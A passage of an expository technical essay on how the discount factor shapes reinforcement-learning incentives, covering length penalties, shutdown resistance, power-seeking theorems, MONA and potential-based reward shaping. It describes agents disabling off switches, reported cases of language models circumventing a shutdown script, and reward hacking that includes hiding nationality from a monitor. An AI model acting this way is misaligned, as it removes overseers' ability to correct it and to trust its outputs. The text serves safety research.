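For long answers, a per-token penalty and a discount factor give very different rewards. With a penalty of c = 0.00015 per token, a correct answer of 8,000 tokens earns −0.2, so the model would do better to give a short wrong answer. With discounting at γ = 0.99985, the same correct answer earns 0.30, and the reward for a correct answer stays above 0 at any length.

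Ayoub and colleagues argue that their conclusions also apply to small penalties per token, which they treat as equivalent to discounting. The equivalence holds if the model only chooses between ways of reaching a correct answer, each with a known length. If answers can be wrong, it depends on whether the penalty also applies to wrong answers. A wrong answer has a discounted reward of 0 at any length, so discounting gives the model no reason to give up early on a question it can't solve, whereas a penalty on every token does.

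Fixed penalties on length have drawn the same objection as a single γ. *Think Dense, Not Long* reports that adding such a penalty to the reward for correctness often reduces accuracy, partly because the penalty doesn't match the difficulty of the question. *SmartThinker* (2026) also criticizes penalties that keep the relative weight of correctness and brevity the same for every question.

One alternative is to set the acceptable length separately for each question. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses the median length of the correct answers the model has just produced for that question. It penalizes only longer answers, in proportion to the excess, and applies the penalty mainly to the steps that contribute least. With γ^K, by contrast, every reasoning token lowers the reward by the same proportion, whether it is part of a needed calculation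 or a repetition. *Know When to Stop* (2026) criticizes length penalties in general for failing to make this distinction, and instead looks for the point where a model starts to drift away from its answer.

These criticisms don't show whether discounting works better than a penalty. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* says using γ to control length is largely unexplored, and suggests studying how the two methods interact and whether combining them helps.

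The trade-off between length and accuracy may also be weaker than the examples with 80% and 90% suggest. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compared several models trained with different methods of length control. In some settings, the accuracy of individual answers leveled off or fell as reasoning grew longer. Even then, the model's most common answer to a question continued to become more accurate, but its individual answers varied more around it. Where longer reasoning lowers the accuracy of a single answer, the shorter policy is better at every γ above 0, including γ = 1.

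## Resisting shutdown and keeping options open

Suppose an agent earns r at every step while it is running, and its operator is about to switch it off, after which it earns nothing. The agent can pay c now to prevent this, for instance by spending a step disabling the switch. It then earns r from the next step on, so by the investment rule it should pay when

γr/(1 − γ) > c.

With c = 5 and r = 1, the break-even discount factor is 5/6, or about 0.833. The most reward the agent will give up to stay on rises steeply as γ approaches 1.

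| γ | Highest price worth paying when r = 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 4 |
| 0.833 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 999 |

If there is only a 10% chance that the operator would switch the agent off, the gain from preventing shutdown is a tenth as large, and the break-even γ rises to 50/51, or about 0.98. If shutdown is certain but ten steps away, and the agent can prevent it only now, the break-even γ is about 0.916.

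If an agent receives a negative reward at every step it runs, and it is patient enough, it will instead accept a one-time penalty to be switched off, just as an owner might pay to dismantle a machine that is expensive to run.

A γ below 5/6 would make the agent too impatient to disable its off switch, but also too impatient to make a repair that gives up 5 reward now and gains 1 per step afterward, because both actions break even at γ = 5/6.

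### Thornley's theorem about patience

Elliott Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proves a general version of this trade-off. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. An earlier theorem in the paper covers agents that can influence the button without using any resources. The theorem about patience counters the objection that interference takes time and energy, so an agent would usually leave the button alone.

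The theorem doesn't mention rewards or γ. It assumes that a number, called a utility, can represent how far the agent achieves its goals at each step, and that the agent's preferences meet four conditions:

- The preference between two options doesn't depend on what other options are available.
- The agent is indifferent between two courses of events with the same utility at every step and the same time of shutdown.
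- Preferences are complete. Of any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- Preferences are transitive. An agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.

In this theorem, patience means that the agent would give up an amount e at an early step to gain ke at a later one, and would refuse an extra e early if it then lost le later. The more patient the agent, the smaller k and l can be.

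The proof compares two courses of events that are identical until the later step, when someone presses the button in one and the other continues. By completeness, the agent prefers to continue, prefers to shut down, or is indifferent. If it prefers to continue, it likes giving up e and continuing with ke extra even better, so by transitivity it prefers that sacrifice to shutdown. If it prefers to shut down, it also prefers shutdown to taking the extra e and continuing with le less, so it forgoes e to be shut down. If it is indifferent, both conclusions follow.

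An agent that maximizes a discounted return meets all four conditions if its reward doesn't depend on whether it interfered with the button. If the later step is m steps after the early one, k and l only have to exceed 1/γ^m, so any γ above 0 makes the agent patient enough for the theorem. With m = 10, the later gain must be more than 1,024 times the sacrifice at γ = 0.5, but only more than about 1.11 times the sacrifice at γ = 0.99.

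Thornley illustrates the result with an agent whose goal is to discover facts. He argues that it should prefer 101 facts at step 2 to 50 facts at step 1 if it is to be of much use. Suppose it is also indifferent between shutting down immediately and spending a step discovering nothing before it shuts down. It would then rather prevent a shutdown at step 2 and discover 101 facts than discover 50 facts and shut down. With discounting, this preference holds for any γ above 50/101, or about 0.495. At γ = 0.99, the agent would give up just under 100 facts to prevent the shutdown.

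The theorem concerns preferences between courses of events, and doesn't show that an agent will ever be able to avoid a shutdown by giving something up, or how much it would have to give up. Thornley calls training impatient agents with discounted rewards promising, but adds that any degree of impatience involves some loss of either usefulness or willingness to shut down. For him, the question is whether people can ensure that interfering with a shutdown would actually require the agent to give up more than it is willing to.

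Training the agent to dislike interfering is one way to raise c. In the example with c = 5 and r = 1, an aversion worth 10 raises the break-even γ from 5/6 to 15/16, and at γ = 0.99 the aversion would have to be worth more than 94 to stop the agent from interfering. Thornley doubts that anyone could verify that an aversion is strong enough, or that it covers every method of interfering. An agent trained not to block access to the button might still build a decoy button or talk its operator out of pressing the real one.

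Another way out is to give up completeness, so that for some pairs of options the agent neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. Slightly improving one option in such a pair then need not make the agent prefer it. An agent that ranks everything by discounted return must have complete preferences, because any two returns are either equal or one is larger.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) questions how much follows from such theorems. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when asked, so its general preference differs from its preference after a request. A designer can similarly make the reward in a Markov decision process depend on whether the operator has asked the agent to stop, which changes the rewards but not γ.

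### What "for most reward functions" means

So far the agent has earned a reward while running and nothing while off. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Alexander Turner and colleagues ask which behavior is optimal across many reward functions, including some that make the off state the best one. They take a reward function, list every way of reassigning its rewards to the states, and count the assignments for which each action is optimal. An action is optimal "for most reward functions" if its count is at least as high as any other action's, whichever reward function they start from.

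Suppose an agent can go left into an off state, where it stays forever, or right into a first room. It can stay in the first room or move on to a second room and stay there. The off state and the two rooms have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 per step in some order. The reward of the starting state doesn't affect the choice.

| Off state | First room | Second room | Going right is better |
|---|---|---|---|
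| 0 | 1 | 2 | at every γ |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | at every γ |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | at every γ |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | when γ is above 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | never |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | never |

Above γ = 0.5, going right is optimal for four of the six reward assignments. Below 0.5, it is optimal for only three. The fourth row changes because the agent must pass through a room with no reward to reach the best one, and an impatient agent won't do that.

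For every value of γ, at least as many reward assignments favor going right as favor going left. If going left is better under some assignment, swapping the rewards of the off state and the first room makes going right better, because the agent can stay in the first room just as it would have stayed in the off state. Each assignment that favors left is therefore paired with one that favors right.

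The size of the advantage depends on γ. If the three rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, going right is optimal with probability 1/2 + γ/6. An agent with γ = 0 gives no weight to later steps, so the second room has no value to it and it is equally likely to go either way. The probability of going right rises to 2/3 as γ approaches 1.

### Which results hold at every discount factor

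Turner and colleagues prove the option-preserving result for every γ from 0 to 1. The result requires that the possibilities after one action include a step-for-step copy of those after the other, as in the example. They say this symmetry is hard to satisfy, but that it plausibly holds when an agent could break a vase, since leaving the vase whole keeps strictly more options open.

Turner and colleagues' result about shutdown applies more widely but covers a narrower range of γ. It applies to agents that maximize average reward per step, which the paper treats as the case γ = 1, so only the states they visit in the long run matter. For most reward functions, these agents end up in the larger of two sets of long-run possibilities, provided that the larger set contains a copy of the smaller. An off state is only one possibility, so if an agent can choose among 1,000 final states with different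 rewards, the off state is the best in only one of every 1,000 ways to assign those rewards. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man, where dying leads to one "game over" screen and staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open.

This result can fail when γ is below 1. Suppose the left path still leads to the off state, but the right path now goes through a two-cell corridor, where the agent can't stop, before reaching a choice between two rooms. One state has a reward of 0 per step, and every other state has a reward of 1.

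If the 0 is in the off state, going right is better. If it is in either corridor cell, going left is better at every γ strictly between 0 and 1, because going right loses a reward that the agent never recovers. If it is in one of the rooms, the agent chooses the other room, so the two directions are equal. They are also equal if the 0 is in the starting state. Going left is therefore better under two assignments and going right under one, even at γ = 0.9999. Missing one reward doesn't change the long-run average, so for an agent that maximizes average reward, going right is better under one assignment and going left under none.

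The failure at γ near 1 depends on the final states having equal rewards. If the rewards of the off state and the two rooms all differ, the direction with the higher average reward is also better for γ close enough to 1, as with the printer and mail loops. Turner and colleagues leave the general connection between average reward and γ near 1 to future work, and only conjecture that optimal policies for γ near 1 tend to seek power by accumulating resources.

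They do prove a weaker result about power itself, which they define as the value an agent could achieve from a state, averaged over a range of reward functions and rescaled to stay finite. Power changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more power at γ = 1 also does so at values close enough to 1. But gaining power can be a detour for most reward functions, so this result doesn't settle which action is optimal.

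*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects to the counting method, arguing that knowing what happens under most rearrangements of an agent's values reveals little about how that agent will behave. Turner and colleagues accept part of this objection. They acknowledge that counting every assignment equally ignores designers' efforts to choose good reward functions, but add that a reward function without bad incentives may be hard to write. The objection seems right for any particular agent, because someone who knows its rewards and its γ doesn't need the count to calculate whether it resists shutdown.

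### Optimal policies and trained systems

Turner and colleagues prove their theorems for optimal policies in finite problems whose state the agent can fully observe. They expect the main conclusions to carry over to trained agents, but they don't prove it.

Experiments on language models give only indirect evidence. Thorstad reviews one in which Schlatter and colleagues had thirteen models solve a series of math problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the script and continued to later problems in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three models by also explaining how to comply.

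Thorstad concludes that unclear instructions may account for much of the behavior. The experiment also doesn't measure patience. A model told to finish a set of problems has a reason to continue for the next few steps, whatever weight it gives to the distant future, and nobody compared models trained with different discount factors.

### A short horizon with an overseer's foresight

If impatience removes both an agent's incentive to avoid shutdown and its ability to plan, a designer can try to supply the planning another way. In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train agents to maximize only the reward for their current step, which is equivalent to γ = 0. An overseer adds a second reward, called approval, for how useful each action seems for the future.

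In the shutdown example, an agent trained this way gives up 5 units of reward to stay on only if the overseer's approval for doing so is worth more than 5. It would give up the same amount to make a useful repair if the overseer could see why the repair was useful. Approval can therefore distinguish between these two actions, which no single γ could do.

Farquhar and colleagues studied multi-step reward hacking rather than shutdown. In multi-step reward hacking, an agent earns a high reward in an undesired way that requires a combination of at least two steps. They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments.

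In the first, a version of the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. It received one reward for writing valid and correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem, and another if its code passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that poor code could pass. Its measured reward was higher than with MONA, but its code did worse on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers had first prompted the model to act as a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, and they believe this affected what it learned.

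In the loan environment, the same model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model encoded the nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor rarely detected this. With MONA, the model's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as is possible without that information.

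The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a grid with two boxes and a hole. Each box pushed into the hole gives a reward of 1, and each step reduces the reward by 0.01. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent is meant to deliver only one. The agent can instead push a box in front of the camera and then deliver both.

Whether blocking the camera is optimal depends on how much the agent discounts later rewards. Suppose the intended delivery takes 5 steps, while the two rewards from cheating arrive after 15 and 25. Ignoring the small penalty per step, the two plans have equal returns when 1 = γ^10 + γ^20, which gives γ ≈ 0.953. The agent does better by blocking the camera only when γ is above this value.

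Farquhar and colleagues varied the number of steps the agent optimized over, not γ. Longer horizons made cheating more likely. A fixed horizon gives a firmer guarantee than a low γ, because rewards beyond it have no direct weight. At γ = 0.5, a reward twenty steps away still outweighs an immediate reward of 1 if it is larger than about 1.05 million.

### How approval can bring the problem back

The benefit of MONA depends on where the approval comes from. In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish the task and used its result as the approval for the summary. The model being trained still maximized only its current reward, but it again learned to hide the nationality in its summary, because the fixed copy picked up the hint and made more accurate decisions. If the approval depends on actual later outcomes, maximizing it for one step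 amounts to maximizing reward over many steps.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend that the overseer judge whether a plan seems good without observing its outcome. Relying on a forecast of the outcome can cause the same problem. If the overseer used a prediction market, traders might spot the hidden nationality and predict a high reward, which would lead the overseer to approve the summary.

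A cautious overseer limits what the agent can learn. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later called brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, since the overseer would not have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate, but advise against using MONA on current systems.

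Less accurate approval also reduced performance in Camera Dropbox. The agent then needed a longer horizon to complete the task. Even with very noisy approval, though, some horizons were long enough for the agent to complete the task but too short for it to cheat.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) tests MONA with an overseer that has to learn what to approve. Using the data released with the original work, it confirms a cheating rate of 91.5% for ordinary training and 0% for MONA with ideal approval. The best learned overseer also prevented all cheating, but the agent did what its designers intended in only 11.9% of cases, compared with 99.9% under ideal approval. These were small pilot runs, and the low figure may reflect too little training. Still, because the agent so rarely did anything useful, the result is weak evidence that learned approval can replace a long horizon.

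MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. An agent could also mislead the overseer about its current action, since approval for that action is part of what it maximizes. Designers can shorten the steps until an overseer can judge each one, but Farquhar and colleagues don't know how short the steps would have to be for very capable systems.

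Training with γ = 0 also doesn't guarantee that an agent will act as if γ were 0. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models trained only to predict the next token still produce coherent paragraphs, and that a model may pursue long plans for reasons that didn't come from its reinforcement learning. MONA removes the incentive that training would otherwise provide for such plans, but the model can keep a tendency it already had.

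## Potential-based reward shaping and its dependence on the discount factor

In MONA, the overseer's approval changes what the agent should do. Designers often want a shaping reward instead, which is meant to leave the best policy unchanged and only help the agent find it sooner. An agent that earns nothing until it reaches a distant goal may wander for a long time before it has anything to learn from, and small rewards along the way can guide it. Jeon, Heim and colleagues note in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* that well-designed shaping can make learning much faster, but naive shaping can conflict with the behavior the designer wants.

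In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point. Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar case, in which a robot soccer player gets an extra reward for touching the ball, so it vibrates against the ball and never tries to score.

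Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the bicycle's problem to a row of four positions with a goal at the end. The move into the goal gives a reward of 100, and every other move gives −1. If the designer adds 3 for each move toward the goal before the final one, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so going back and forth gains 1 every two steps. Without discounting, the agent should go back and forth forever. With discounting, an agent next to the goal should turn back and loop when (2γ − 1)/(1 − γ²) is more than 100, or when γ is above about 0.995. Under the original rewards, it should go to the goal at every γ above 0.

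### The theorem and its conditions

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a way to avoid such loops in 1999. The designer attaches a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state s, usually a higher number for a more promising state. A move from s to s′ then earns the shaping reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Without discounting, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 in Klassen's row add 3 to the reward for each step forward and subtract 3 for each step back. These changes cancel over the loop, so it now loses 2 every two steps.

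The theorem guarantees that adding a shaping reward of this form never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the original rewards and transition probabilities are. Conversely, if a designer knows nothing about the transitions or the original rewards, no other added reward that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state is sure to leave the optimal policies unchanged.

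In a task that never ends, the first part requires γ to be below 1 and the potential to stay within fixed limits. In a task that can end, a potential of zero in every final state is enough.

Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) stress in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that shaping rewards that are not potential-based can also leave the optimal policies unchanged in a particular environment. In the left-or-right problem, going left gives a reward of 1 now and going right gives 2 a step later. A bonus of 0.5 for going left is not potential-based, because an agent could collect it on every loop. At γ = 0.9, going right is still optimal, since 1.5 is less than 1.8. But the bonus raises the break-even discount factor from 0.5 to 0.75, so an agent with a γ of 0.6 would now wrongly go left.

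Designers usually know something about the environment, for example that a robot can't jump across a grid. *Calculus on MDPs* shows that the potential form is still the only safe one when the designer knows that certain moves are impossible. This result requires that whenever two different states can follow the current one, different actions can lead to them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes every change to a reward function that preserves the optimal policies, including changes other than adding a reward.

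### Why the shaping rewards cancel

Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted sum of its first n shaping rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(n−1)[γΦ(s_n) − Φ(s_(n−1))].

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied by γ, contains −γΦ(s₁). Every potential between the first and the last cancels in the same way, which leaves

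γ^n Φ(s_n) − Φ(s₀).

As n grows, γ^n shrinks to zero, so if the potential is bounded, the whole sum approaches −Φ(s₀). The agent can't influence this value because it depends only on the starting state. The cancellation works only if the shaping reward uses the same γ that the agent uses to discount.

The result holds for every sequence of states, so chance doesn't affect it. Under any policy, the value of each state s falls by exactly Φ(s). Klassen points out that shaping therefore preserves near-optimal policies as well as optimal ones. If one policy's value from some state was 3 higher than another's, it is still 3 higher after shaping.

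Shaping therefore doesn't move any break-even discount factor, as long as the designer recalculates the shaping rewards for each γ. In the left-or-right problem, give the right-hand state a potential of 5 and the others zero. Going right now earns 5γ immediately, and the step back earns 2 − 5 = −3. The discounted total is 5γ − 3γ = 2γ, the same as without shaping, so the switch is still at γ = 0.5. At γ = 0.4, going right earns 2 immediately and going left earns 1, but going left is still better because the discounted total for going right is only 0.8.

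A loop can therefore contain moves with positive shaping rewards. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) corrects the common claim that a loop produces no shaping reward at all. The proof shows only that the agent can't raise its discounted total by looping.

In 2012, Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem to potentials that change during training. The shaping reward for each move must use the old state's potential at the time the agent leaves it and the new state's potential at the time the agent arrives. Bahrpeyma warns that the cancellation fails if a program stores old moves and later updates only the arrival potential.

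### How γ decides whether progress earns a reward

Suppose an agent is in a state with a potential of 10 and can move forward to 10.5, stay where it is, or move back to 9.5.

| γ | Forward to 10.5 | Stay at 10 | Back to 9.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.55 | −1 | −1.45 |
| 0.952 | 0 | −0.476 | −0.952 |
| 0.99 | +0.395 | −0.1 | −0.595 |
| 1 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

When the agent moves in the direction the designer wants, it receives a penalty at γ = 0.9 and a reward at γ = 0.99. The sign changes at γ = 10/10.5, or about 0.952. This was also the break-even value for the stock of fish growing by 5% per step, because the potential here also grows by 5%, from 10 to 10.5.

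The optimal policy is the same in every row because later shaping rewards offset the differences in the immediate ones. From a state with potential Φ, the discounted sum of all future shaping rewards is −Φ. At γ = 0.9, moving forward gives −0.55 now and 0.9 × (−10.5) afterward, for a total of −10. Staying gives −1 now and 0.9 × (−10) afterward, which also totals −10, and moving back has the same total.

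Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, give the general condition. If the potential is positive, an improvement of δ earns a negative shaping reward when

δ < (1 − γ)Φ(s)/γ.

From a potential of 10, a move must raise the potential by more than 1.11 to earn a positive shaping reward at γ = 0.9, but by only more than 0.101 at γ = 0.99. If the potential starts at zero and rises by the same amount with each move, progress stops earning a reward after γ/(1 − γ) moves, whatever the step size. This is 9 moves at γ = 0.9, 19 at 0.95 and 99 at 0.99. The required improvement grows with Φ(s), so small improvements are most likely to earn a reward of the wrong sign where a positive potential is high. Müller and Kudenko write that this is most likely where it is low, which contradicts their own formula.

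Negative potentials reverse the problem, because they can reward an agent for standing still or moving away from the goal. A common choice is minus the distance to the goal. At γ = 0.9, an agent that moves back from −10 to −10.5 earns +0.55, and one that stays at −10 earns +1. In one of the original 1999 experiments, which Klassen describes, a robot on a grid lost 1 per step and its moves worked 80% of the time. The potential was minus the distance divided by 0.8. The experiment used γ = 1, where standing still earns no shaping reward. At γ = 0.9, a robot 50 cells from the goal would earn 6.25 for standing still, more than the 1 it loses per step, but going to the goal would still be optimal.

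One remedy is a potential that grows by a constant factor instead of a constant amount. The sign of the shaping reward then depends only on the size of the improvement, not on where it happens. Müller and Kudenko set the potential to 32 raised to the power of a progress score between 0 and 1. On a 25-by-25 grid with the goal 48 moves from the start, each move toward the goal multiplies this potential by about 1.075. Every such move before the last therefore earns a positive shaping reward if γ is above about 0.930, and none does if γ is below that.

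### What the sign does to learning

After each move, Q-learning adjusts its estimate of the action's value toward the reward plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state. Müller and Kudenko show that if every estimate starts at the same number, Q₀, the first update raises an action's estimate only if the action's reward, including shaping, is more than (1 − γ)Q₀. If Q₀ is zero, the sign of that reward determines whether the estimate rises or falls.

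The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimated value. With Q₀ at zero and no reward besides the shaping reward, an agent with γ = 0.99 that happens to step from a potential of 10 to 10.5 raises its estimate for that action and tends to repeat it. At γ = 0.9 the same step lowers the estimate, so the agent next tries the actions it hasn't taken yet. It can still learn that moving forward is best, but only after trying the alternatives in one state after another. With a negative potential, the first action the agent tries may earn a positive reward even if it leads away from the goal, and the agent may then keep repeating it.

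In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora explains why shaping affects the speed of learning but not its result. An agent with shaping makes the same updates as it would without shaping if each state's potential were added to its initial estimates for that state. Bahrpeyma adds that the proof covers estimates stored in a table and does not automatically extend to neural networks.

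The best first guess to use as the potential is each state's true value under an optimal policy. In a deterministic environment, every optimal action then earns a shaped reward of exactly 0, and every other action earns less. The true values depend on γ, so the ideal potential does too. If the only reward is at the goal, the potential should rise by about 11% with each step toward the goal at γ = 0.9, but by only about 1% at γ = 0.99.

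Even this potential can fail if the estimates start in the wrong place. Müller and Kudenko tried it on the 25-by-25 grid. With estimates starting at 0, the agent soon found short routes but took much longer to settle on them. With estimates starting at 1 or −1, it had not learned the task after 100,000 steps. The best starting point was just below zero. (The paper gives it as 0.01, but the argument requires −0.01.)

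Changing the starting estimates is difficult with a neural network, so Müller and Kudenko shift the potential instead. Subtracting b/(1 − γ) from the potential of every state except the final ones adds b to every reward except the last. If the ordinary reward per step is r, they recommend

b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r,

which cancels the effects of both the starting estimates and the reward per step. They tested several values of b in four settings. In Cart Pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart.

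| Task | γ | Reward per step | Recommended b | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, reward at the goal | 0.95 | 0 | −0.05, 0 or 0.05, depending on Q₀ | only the recommended b led to the optimal policy |
| Grid, cost per step | 0.95 | −1 | 0.95, 1 or 1.05, depending on Q₀ | only the recommended b sped up learning, and some runs still failed |
| Cart Pole | 0.99 | +1 | about −1 | faster than no shaping with b at or below 0, almost no success above 0 |
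| Mountain car | 0.99 | −1 | about 1 | best at 1, also reliable at 0, unreliable at the other values |

Each shift doesn't change the preferences between states, so the shifted potentials are equivalent in theory. Bahrpeyma cites the results as evidence that a guarantee about optimal policies doesn't predict how well an agent learns. The Cart Pole results support the formula less strongly than the others, because any b at or below zero worked. Müller and Kudenko also used only one γ for each task, so their experiments don't show how learning speed changes with γ, although they do show that the sign and size of the shaped rewards matter.

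### A constant potential is a living reward

The shift works because a constant potential isn't neutral when γ is below 1. If every state before the end has the same potential c, each move between them earns γc − c, which is

−(1 − γ)c.

A constant potential c gives the agent a living reward of (γ − 1)c at each step, which has the opposite sign to c when γ < 1. To add 1 to every reward, the designer needs a potential of −10 at γ = 0.9, −20 at γ = 0.95 and −100 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1, a constant potential does not change the rewards.

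A living reward can change whether an agent should end an episode. Shaping with a constant potential c adds a living reward of −(1 − γ)c to every move but the last, yet by the theorem it doesn't change which policy is optimal. The final state has a potential of zero, so the last move earns −c instead, and the discounted shaping rewards total −c however long the episode lasts. The table shows what an agent receives at γ = 0.95 with a constant potential of 20.

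| Length of episode | Discounted total before the last move | Discounted reward for the last move | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | −3.71 | −16.29 | −20 |
| 20 steps | −12.45 | −7.55 | −20 |
| 100 steps | −19.88 | −0.12 | −20 |
| Endless | −20 | none | −20 |

A short episode avoids most of the penalties of 1 per step, but the penalty on the last move makes up the difference, so the agent gains nothing by stopping early. If the designer also gives the final state a potential of 20, the penalty on the last move is only 1. The discounted total is then −20(1 − 0.95^n) for an episode of n steps, so the agent benefits from ending early. Müller and Kudenko find that Sun and colleagues omitted the larger final penalty in earlier work that added the same constant to every reward.

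The final shaping reward can also mislead an agent that is still learning. In the grid with a reward of −1 per step, the recommended shift lowered the potential by about 20, so the last move of an episode brought a shaping reward of about 20. The program also gave this reward when it stopped an episode at the 250-step limit, wherever the agent was. In some runs, the agent kept returning to a cell where an earlier episode had run out of time. In each run with the recommended shift, the agent either learned the task very quickly or did not learn it within 250,000 steps.

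### When an episode ends with potential left over

If an episode ends after n steps in a state whose potential isn't zero, the discounted shaping rewards add up to γ^n Φ(s_n) − Φ(s₀). The agent can't change Φ(s₀), but it can often choose where and when to finish, so γ^n Φ(s_n) acts as an extra terminal reward.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states, each one move away from a state with a potential of zero. One gives no reward but has a potential of 1,000. The other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. Without shaping, the agent should choose the reward of 100 at every γ. With shaping, the rewards for the two moves become 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the final state with no reward looks better when γ is above 10/99, or about 0.101. The mistake in the shaping makes the best choice depend on γ, which it didn't in the original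 problem.

Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward for the last move, but that isn't enough. Suppose each ending is now two moves away, and the intermediate states have potentials of 1,000 and 10. The first moves earn 1,000γ and 10γ. If the last moves earn only their ordinary rewards, the routes are worth 1,000γ and 110γ, so the agent chooses the worthless ending at every γ above 0.

He corrects this by setting the potential of the last state to zero while still calculating the shaping reward for the last move. The shaping reward for that move then subtracts 1,000 on one route and 10 on the other. The totals are 0 and 100γ, as they were without shaping.

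The rule also applies if a time limit ends the episode, whatever state the agent is in. Suppose an episode stops after 100 steps. At the start, the agent can either collect a reward of 5 and finish in a state with a potential of 0, or pass up the reward and finish in a state with a potential of 10. Without the correction, passing up the reward is better when 10γ^100 is more than 5, which happens when γ is above about 0.993. With γ = 0.9, the mistake wouldn't show in the agent's behavior, because a potential 100 steps away has almost no weight. Grześ notes that a state needs a potential of zero only in episodes that stop there, so it can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue.

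If a program learns the potential during training, nothing ensures that the potential will be zero at final states. Bahrpeyma therefore says that the designer has to impose this condition explicitly.

### What the correction costs

The correction can make reaching the goal look bad early in learning, because the move into the goal earns the goal's reward minus the potential of the state before it. If the goal gives 1 and the previous state has a potential of 10, the agent receives −9 for reaching the goal. Müller and Kudenko conclude that, when estimates start at zero and the only reward is 1 at the goal, any state next to an ending should have a potential between 0 and 1. Reaching the goal then earns a positive reward, and ending anywhere else earns a negative one.

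Setting the final potential to zero keeps shaping from changing the optimal policy, but it also removes useful information from failed attempts. In *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) consider tasks whose only reward is at the goal. With the final potential at zero, every episode that starts in s₀ and stops before the goal has the same return, −Φ(s₀), whether the agent almost arrived or went the wrong way. Cipollone and colleagues therefore keep the final potentials, which can change the optimal policy, and train two learners on the same experience. The first receives the shaped rewards and decides where to explore. The second receives only the original rewards, and its policy converges to an optimal one for the original task. The second learner must use a method that can learn from actions another policy chose.

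Very long episodes cause another problem when the extra reward is a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states. Forbes and colleagues describe a method that gives these bonuses as usual and subtracts them all at the last step. Because the last step is discounted more heavily than earlier ones, the deduction has to be larger than the bonus it cancels. At γ = 0.99, canceling a bonus of 1 from 1,000 steps earlier requires a final penalty of about 23,000, compared with about 2.7 at γ = 0.999.

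They used the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent almost never scores without a bonus for exploring, to test this method and two others that preserve the optimal policies. None did better than the uncorrected bonus, even though that bonus can change which policy is optimal. Their own method did do better. It changes a bonus only when the agent's current value estimates imply that the bonus would alter which actions are best, so its protection depends on how accurate those estimates are. The cancellation in potential-based shaping holds regardless of the agent's estimates.

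## Rewards built for one discount factor and used with another

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy only if the shaping reward uses the agent's own discount factor. A designer can easily break this condition by rewarding plain progress, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which is the shaping reward for a discount factor of 1, or by changing the agent's γ without updating the shaping rewards.

Suppose the shaping reward uses β while the agent discounts with γ. A move from s to s′ then earns βΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which equals

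[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (β − γ)Φ(s′).

The part in brackets is the correct shaping reward, and its discounted sum is −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. The rest doesn't cancel, so the total is

−Φ(s₀) + (β − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …].

The mismatch therefore acts as an extra reward of (β − γ)Φ for each state the agent enters. If β is above γ, the agent gains by spending time in high-potential states, even if it never reaches the goal, whereas it loses by entering them if β is below γ.

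### An agent that never finishes

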